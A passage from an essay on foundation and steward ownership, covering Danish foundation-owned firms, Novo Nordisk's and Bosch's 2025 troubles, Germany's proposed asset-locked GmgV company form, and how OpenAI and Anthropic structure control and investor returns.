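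Denmark may be an unusually good place for such foundations. Thomsen and colleagues mention low corruption and high taxes on private wealth, which made it less costly for founders to give their companies away. Denmark also has a specialized regulator for these foundations. The United States has discouraged the same arrangement since 1969 by heavily taxing private foundations that hold more than 20 percent of a company's voting stock.

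It is even harder to generalize from these companies to a start-up with a veto share. Novo Nordisk can pay for new factories out of its profits, but a start-up often has none. Thomsen himself expects long-term ownership to have greater advantages in large firms than in small start-ups, and the poor results of small foundation-owned companies in Denmark are consistent with this. None of the studies described here tests companies with veto shares.

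### Why it can work without controlling shareholders

Shareholders in an ordinary company have a reason to watch the managers, because waste costs them money. A foundation's directors don't lose anything personally if the managers waste money or expand the company to increase their own power. Why, then, aren't foundation-owned companies much less efficient?

Henry Hansmann's answer, proposed in 1980, was that patients can't easily judge the quality of a hospital's care, so they may prefer one without owners who profit from providing worse care. But this doesn't explain Carlsberg, because customers can judge beer by drinking it.

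Hwang and Lund (2025) offer a broader theory in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, arguing that a purpose can partly replace shareholder control. It gives managers a direction, so they have less freedom to pursue their own projects, and it motivates employees who believe in it. Employees, customers and others can also hold managers to it. For example, if scientists at a drug company care about curing diabetes, they will object when managers neglect research, even though no shareholder has told them to.

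Schröder and Thomsen found some evidence for both theories. As Hansmann would predict, the advantage of foundation ownership was larger in pharmaceuticals and medical equipment, where customers find it hard to judge quality. Foundation-owned companies were also more likely to publish a purpose beyond profit. This only weakly supports Hwang and Lund's theory, because any company can publish a purpose, and the comparison doesn't show that the purpose changed how managers behaved.

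If Hwang and Lund are right, a veto share is not enough by itself, because it can't make employees care about a vague purpose.

Hansmann and Thomsen emphasize supervision instead. They use "managerial distance" to mean how separate a foundation and its company are in practice. Distance is low when the same people sit on both boards, and high when the foundation has an independent board that can judge the managers as an outside owner would. In their 2021 study of Danish companies, greater distance was associated with better performance.

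This is a problem for the veto-share model, in which the managers are often the stewards and there is hardly any distance between the two roles. Thomsen, in *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*, warns that even foundation ownership needs exceptional leadership and strong governance.

### What happened at Novo Nordisk and Bosch in 2025

Novo Nordisk lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, and its share price fell sharply. In 2025 it replaced its chief executive and announced about 9,000 job cuts. In October, the company announced that its chair, Helge Lund, and six other independent directors would leave. They had wanted to renew the board gradually, while the foundation wanted a more extensive renewal. In November, shareholders elected a new board chaired by Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair and a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk.

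Novo Nordisk's foundation removed most of the company's board within weeks, although critics of foundation ownership fear that nobody will remove failing leaders. The removal is consistent with the 2018 survival study, in which managers of foundation-owned companies normally left less often than managers of family firms, but a loss-making year increased departures more than at family firms.

Outside investors own most of the shares, but they could not have stopped the foundation and cannot remove its directors if the new strategy fails. Having the same person chair both boards also reduced the foundation's distance from the company's management just when the company most needed independent judgment.

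The foundation itself bears much of the loss in a bad year. BioSpace's *Novo Holdings assets fell 34% in 2025 as its namesake drugmaker struggled* (2026) reports that the holding company's assets dropped from €142 billion to €93 billion. An ordinary investor could have sold its shares to limit the loss, but the foundation has to keep its A shares. Its charitable grants may shrink too, since the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* notes that Novo Holdings' results influence how much the foundation gives.

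Bosch announced in September 2025 that it would cut about 13,000 jobs, mostly in Germany, on top of about 9,000 cuts it had already announced. It blamed high costs and weak demand in its car-parts business. Activist investors and hedge funds could not have forced these cuts on Bosch. Its owners can accept lower profits for longer than most, but they can't increase demand for car parts, and a company that has to finance itself from its own earnings eventually has to cut costs.

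## Can the lock be made permanent, and would it hold in an AI company?

If a company's stewards and the Purpose Foundation, which holds the veto share, agree to drop the rules, usually nobody else can stop them. The German government wants to create a stricter company form, the GmgV, with an asset lock that members could not remove even by unanimous vote.

### From an academic draft to a government plan

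Deloitte Legal's *The company with asset lock (Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen)* traces the idea to a 2020 academic draft. The draft proposed a variant of Germany's ordinary limited company, the GmbH, in which shareholders would permanently give up their claim to profits. After heavy criticism, its authors renamed the form and added safeguards for creditors and against abuse, but kept the lock.

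*Einführung einer neuen Rechtsform, einer Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2024) is a lobby-register entry by Stiftung Verantwortungseigentum, an association that campaigns for a new legal form, a company with locked assets. The association describes the owners of such a company as trustees who run and develop it but don't treat it as personal wealth. Armin Steuernagel, one of Purpose's founders, also co-founded the association.

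In their 2025 coalition agreement, Germany's CDU, CSU and SPD promised a separate legal form with an unalterable asset lock and no tax privileges or penalties. The previous government had similar plans but never carried them out, according to PwC Deutschland's *Update zur Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2026). On 4 March 2026, the justice and finance ministries (BMJV and BMF) published a six-page outline of the legal form, *Rahmenkonzept für eine Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2026).

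No draft law appears to have followed. The succession adviser Thorsten Luber attacked the plan in a November press release, *Neue Rechtsform für Unternehmensnachfolge* (2026), but he was still responding to the March framework. The coalition had promised the GmgV and a reform of cooperative law in the same sentence, and the cooperative reform is much further along. Piening's *Neues Genossenschaftsgesetz* (2026) reports that the Bundestag gave that bill its first reading on 14 October.

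### What the GmgV would lock

The ministries propose these rules:

- The company must keep its profits. It may not pay profits or assets to members or third parties, directly or indirectly.
- Members cannot remove the lock by amending the articles or converting the company into another German form. The ministries want to allow conversion into another EU country's form only if that form has a comparable lock, and still have to square this with EU law.
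- Managers may not receive performance-related pay, and nobody may finance the company in return for a share of its profits. Salaries and interest must stay at customary levels.
- Every GmgV must join a cooperative auditing association, which checks compliance with the lock every year or two. Very small companies might get some relief.
- A departing member receives at most what she put in.
- If the company closes, whatever remains after it has paid creditors and former members goes to another GmgV or the state treasury.

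Suppose five engineers each put €10,000 into a GmgV that grows to be worth €20 million. An engineer who leaves gets no more than €10,000. If all five close the company, they get €50,000 between them, and another GmgV or the state gets the rest.

Members could not sell or bequeath their membership, and each would normally have one vote. But the ministries would let a founder who brings in a company keep extra votes or a veto, so a GmgV could start with a founder as dominant as Sharetribe's founders were before 2025.

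Purpose lets companies donate profits, as Zeiss does through its foundation, but the lock's ban on payments to third parties, read literally, would rule this out. The lock is looser than Purpose's model about sales of the business. Nobody could buy the memberships, but the members could apparently sell the business itself, as long as the money stayed in the company. Purpose's veto share normally covers such sales, and the ministries are considering whether to let founders add permanent rules about them.

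### Could Sharetribe have used it?

A German company with Sharetribe's terms would probably break these rules. Sharetribe sold shares for €20 and promised to buy them back for €100 out of its profits. If the investors were members of a GmgV, they could get back only the €20. If they were outside creditors, the price would be fixed, but when they were paid would still depend on profits, and the ministries want to exclude profit-linked terms from financing contracts. A return of 17.5 percent a year might also exceed customary interest.

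The company could take out an ordinary loan instead. At 8 percent, interest on Sharetribe's €1.12 million would have been about €90,000 a year from 2018, three years before the company first made a profit. A buy-back from profits requires no payments in those years, so it suits a young company.

The academic draft was more generous, allowing non-voting shares with a right to profits, according to the German lawyers' association in *Stellungnahme des Deutschen Anwaltvereins* (Deutscher Anwaltverein, 2026). The association notes that "Purpose" companies already use such arrangements, and that limiting companies to bank loans would ignore their needs, especially early on. Under the ministries' version, start-ups would have to keep using the veto share, and the GmgV would mostly suit established businesses with steady profits.

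### The case for a permanent lock

The main argument is that owners cannot make this promise credibly under existing company law. The lawyers' association, which opposes the plan, explains that shareholders of a German company can always change its articles. The articles may require unanimity, but a clause that removes shareholders' power to change them is void.

If the engineers with the €20 million company could abolish the lock by a unanimous vote, each would gain about €4 million by voting yes, and they might run the company with that payout in mind from the start. The ministries therefore insist that the lock be absolute, since its purpose is to keep members' financial interests from affecting their decisions. With an absolute lock, employees and customers would no longer have to trust every future member or the Purpose Foundation, though they would still have to trust the Bundestag,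 which can amend the law.

Succession is the more practical argument. Hundreds of thousands of medium-sized companies will be looking for a successor in the coming years, according to the Greens' July 2026 motion *Neue Rechtsform „Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen“ praxistauglich gestalten und zügig einführen* (Beck, Tesfaiesus and colleagues, 2026). A manager who could run the company but cannot afford to buy it could join a GmgV and take over. But the retiring owner has to be willing to give up what a buyer would pay, and many owners rely on that money for their old age.

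Supporters also want to spare founders the cost of a foundation. The ministries' choice of auditor may defeat this aim because, as the lawyers note, a cooperative audit is much stricter and more laborious than state supervision of foundations. The academic draft would have required the company only to publish an annual report on its asset lock, which would be cheaper, but nobody would have to check the report.

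### Idle capital, hard financing and the dead hand

The Deutscher Anwaltverein objects most strongly to the lock's permanence. It describes the plan as rule by the "dead hand", because founders would bind people who join decades later, in markets nobody can foresee. German law usually limits such power. People can end long-term contracts for good reason, and even a foundation can change its articles under certain conditions.

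A supporter can answer that the founder would control rather little. Future members could change products, strategy and managers, or close the company. They could not take its money, but all of them would know this when they joined. I find this persuasive for the ban on payouts, but less so for the ban on profit-linked finance, which could stop members from saving a company they want to keep.

The critics' best point is about financing. A GmgV that needs more money than its profits provide has to borrow, and lenders want interest even in bad years. It cannot offer its shares as security, and in a crisis its creditors cannot swap their debt for shares, which is a common way to rescue a sound business with too much debt. If it goes bankrupt, nobody can buy the shares and keep the company running, so creditors are more likely to break it up. Supporters can point to Zeiss and other foundation-owned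 companies that have grown without selling control, but those companies were mostly well established when their founders gave them away.

The lawyers also worry that a successful GmgV must keep profits it can't use, which shareholders could otherwise have invested in a new business or given away. The ministries see retained profits as an advantage because they strengthen the company over the long term. Either view can be right, depending on whether the company still has good uses for the money. Members of a shrinking business would have little reason to wind it up, since they would lose their jobs and gain nothing from the proceeds.

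Tax would take some of the surplus. Nobody inherits a GmgV, so the ministries would charge a substitute for inheritance tax at regular intervals. The lawyers expect a charge every 30 years of 30 to 50 percent for assets above €26 million that don't qualify for relief, which works out to about 1 to 1.7 percent a year. Business assets should qualify for the usual relief, so the tax may fall mainly on idle money.

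Other professional bodies doubt that Germany needs the form. The DIHK, which represents the chambers of commerce, calls it the wrong priority in its *Stellungnahme* (2026) because it won't help growth or competitiveness. The Bundessteuerberaterkammer, the tax advisers' chamber, argues in its *Stellungnahme zum Rahmenkonzept für eine Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen (GmgV)* (2026) that companies can already achieve the same aims. But the Deutscher Notarverein, a notaries' association, welcomes the plan in its *Rahmenkonzept des BMJV und BMF für eine Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2026).

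The lawyers' alternative is very close to Purpose's. A company could require unanimity for certain changes and give a foundation a veto over them. The lawyers prefer this because German courts can review how the foundation uses its veto, which it may not abuse and must exercise with due loyalty to the company. A court might therefore overrule a foundation that blocked a sale needed to save the business. This would make the veto less rigid, but it also makes a German veto share less secure than its wording suggests.

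Even if the statute made the lock permanent, it would still have gaps. The lawyers mention that a company could move profits out by paying inflated prices to suppliers its members partly own. The ministries have not settled whether the lock extends to subsidiaries. The auditing associations would also audit companies whose articles they had helped write. The Purpose Foundation has a similar conflict of interest, because it accepts fees from the companies it polices.

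### Who controls OpenAI and Anthropic?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a Purpose veto share, and no other large AI developer appears to have one. OpenAI and Anthropic are both American public benefit corporations, and each has a separate body that chooses directors and is supposed to protect the company's mission.

At OpenAI, that body is a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports that the foundation owns 26 percent of the company and can appoint and remove every director. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, its safety committee can also halt the release of an AI model, even one that meets the company's safety thresholds. This power is broader than Purpose's veto, which never covers product decisions. Normally, though, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

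OpenAI used to come closer to the profit principle. From 2019 it capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the first investors, and anything above the caps would have gone to the non-profit. It gave up the caps in the October 2025 restructuring.

Anthropic divides control between a trust and its founders. According to the prospectus for its November 2026 stock-market listing (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board through a special share without economic rights. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds another such share, with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) adds that the founders' share disappears if fewer than three of them remain in their company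 for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date.

Like a steward share, the founders' special share separates votes from money and depends on the people who hold it. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the prospectus calls the founders "stewards of our mission". But Purpose's model caps a founder's return, whereas each of these founders also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, or roughly 1.4 percent of the company. Each stake was worth about $21 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the listing. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake, which would still leave them about $4 billion each.

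| | Company with a Purpose veto share | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors? | Stewards | OpenAI Foundation | Trust chooses four of seven, founders' company the rest |
| Are investors' returns capped? | Yes | Not since October 2025 | No |
| Who can block what? | Foundation can block a sale or a change to the ownership rules | Foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release | Founders can defeat any general shareholder proposal |

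### Can anyone override the guardians?

Before the listing, a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust, according to Fortune (2026). The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found no such clause in the company's pre-listing charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, public investors can't remove the trust alone, but the founders and employees together can, and they have a great deal of money in Anthropic's shares. In a company with a veto share, the stewards have no similar power to overrule the foundation.

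The trust's everyday influence is also indirect. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can choose directors who would stop a dangerous release, but they cannot stop it themselves.

OpenAI's rules rest partly on its agreement with state officials. One observer quoted by Fortune would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the officials to loosen its terms to make a stock-market listing easier.

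OpenAI's history also shows that a legal right may be hard to use. In November 2023, the non-profit's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to leave, investors applied pressure, and four days later he was back. Most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not over safety, so the episode doesn't clearly show whether the board could defend the mission. But the board's decision was reversed even though nobody had bought its votes or challenged them in court. A veto share would not have helped, because it cannot stop employees from threatening to leave.

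### Is Novo Nordisk a good guide to OpenAI?

Novo Nordisk shows that a foundation can keep control of a huge listed company, but it may be a weak precedent for OpenAI because its foundation seldom has to choose between its purpose and its investors. Selling more effective drugs helps patients, raises the share price and pays for the foundation's grants. When the foundation replaced most of the company's board in 2025, the company was losing ground to a competitor, and outside shareholders also wanted better results. OpenAI's foundation, by contrast, may have to hold back a profitable model because it is dangerous, at great cost to investors.

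One reply is that drug companies face this conflict too, for instance over prices and side effects. But regulators decide whether a drug is safe enough to sell, so Novo Nordisk's foundation doesn't have to make that decision alone.

Another reply is that the two foundations' financial interests are similar. OpenAI's foundation owns 26 percent of its company, and Novo Nordisk's owns 28.1 percent through its holding company. This makes the comparison fairer but hardly reassuring. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a delay that reduced its value by a tenth would cost the foundation $26 billion it could have spent on charity. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a non-profit law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks that in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has kept the chair of its safety committee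 off the company's board, which should help.

I think Novo Nordisk is good evidence that a foundation can keep control of a company while outsiders own most of the shares. We can't learn much from it about whether a foundation would give up a large part of its own wealth to prevent harm.

### Could capped returns pay for frontier computing?

Anthropic's listing suggests that investors will give up control. Buyers of its public shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote, according to the prospectus passage Lichtenberg quotes. Ziel, the small clothing company, struggled to find investors on such terms. Unlike Ziel, Anthropic could offer investors an unlimited share in the growth of one of the world's most valuable companies.

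Anthropic's prospectus includes $417 billion in future computing and infrastructure leases, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and the money it has raised at $141 billion.

With Sharetribe's fivefold cap, Anthropic would owe $705 billion on that $141 billion. If it used 40 percent of its profits to buy back the shares, it would need almost $1.8 trillion in profits to finish. That is conceivable for a company that investors value at $1.5 trillion, but the buybacks would leave it less money for computing. A lab that did this while its rivals put everything into new data centers would probably fall behind.

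A cap would cost some investors much more than others. Someone who bought at a $1.5 trillion valuation would reach a fivefold return only if Anthropic became worth about $7.5 trillion, so the cap would take little from the return they could realistically expect. The earliest investors took the greatest risk and would lose most of their gains. OpenAI allowed for this by setting its original caps very high, and it raised billions of dollars under them. It later argued that investors wanted conventional shares in return for the larger sums it now needed.

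A lab can also lease data centers for its computing without selling shares. The owner receives rent rather than a share of profits, so a lease already limits the return on capital. But rent is due even when revenue disappoints, and landlords and lenders want to see enough cash to cover it. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, nearly all of it from investors whose returns have no cap. A lab with capped returns would need investors willing to provide such a reserve, and a GmgV could not offer them any share of profits.
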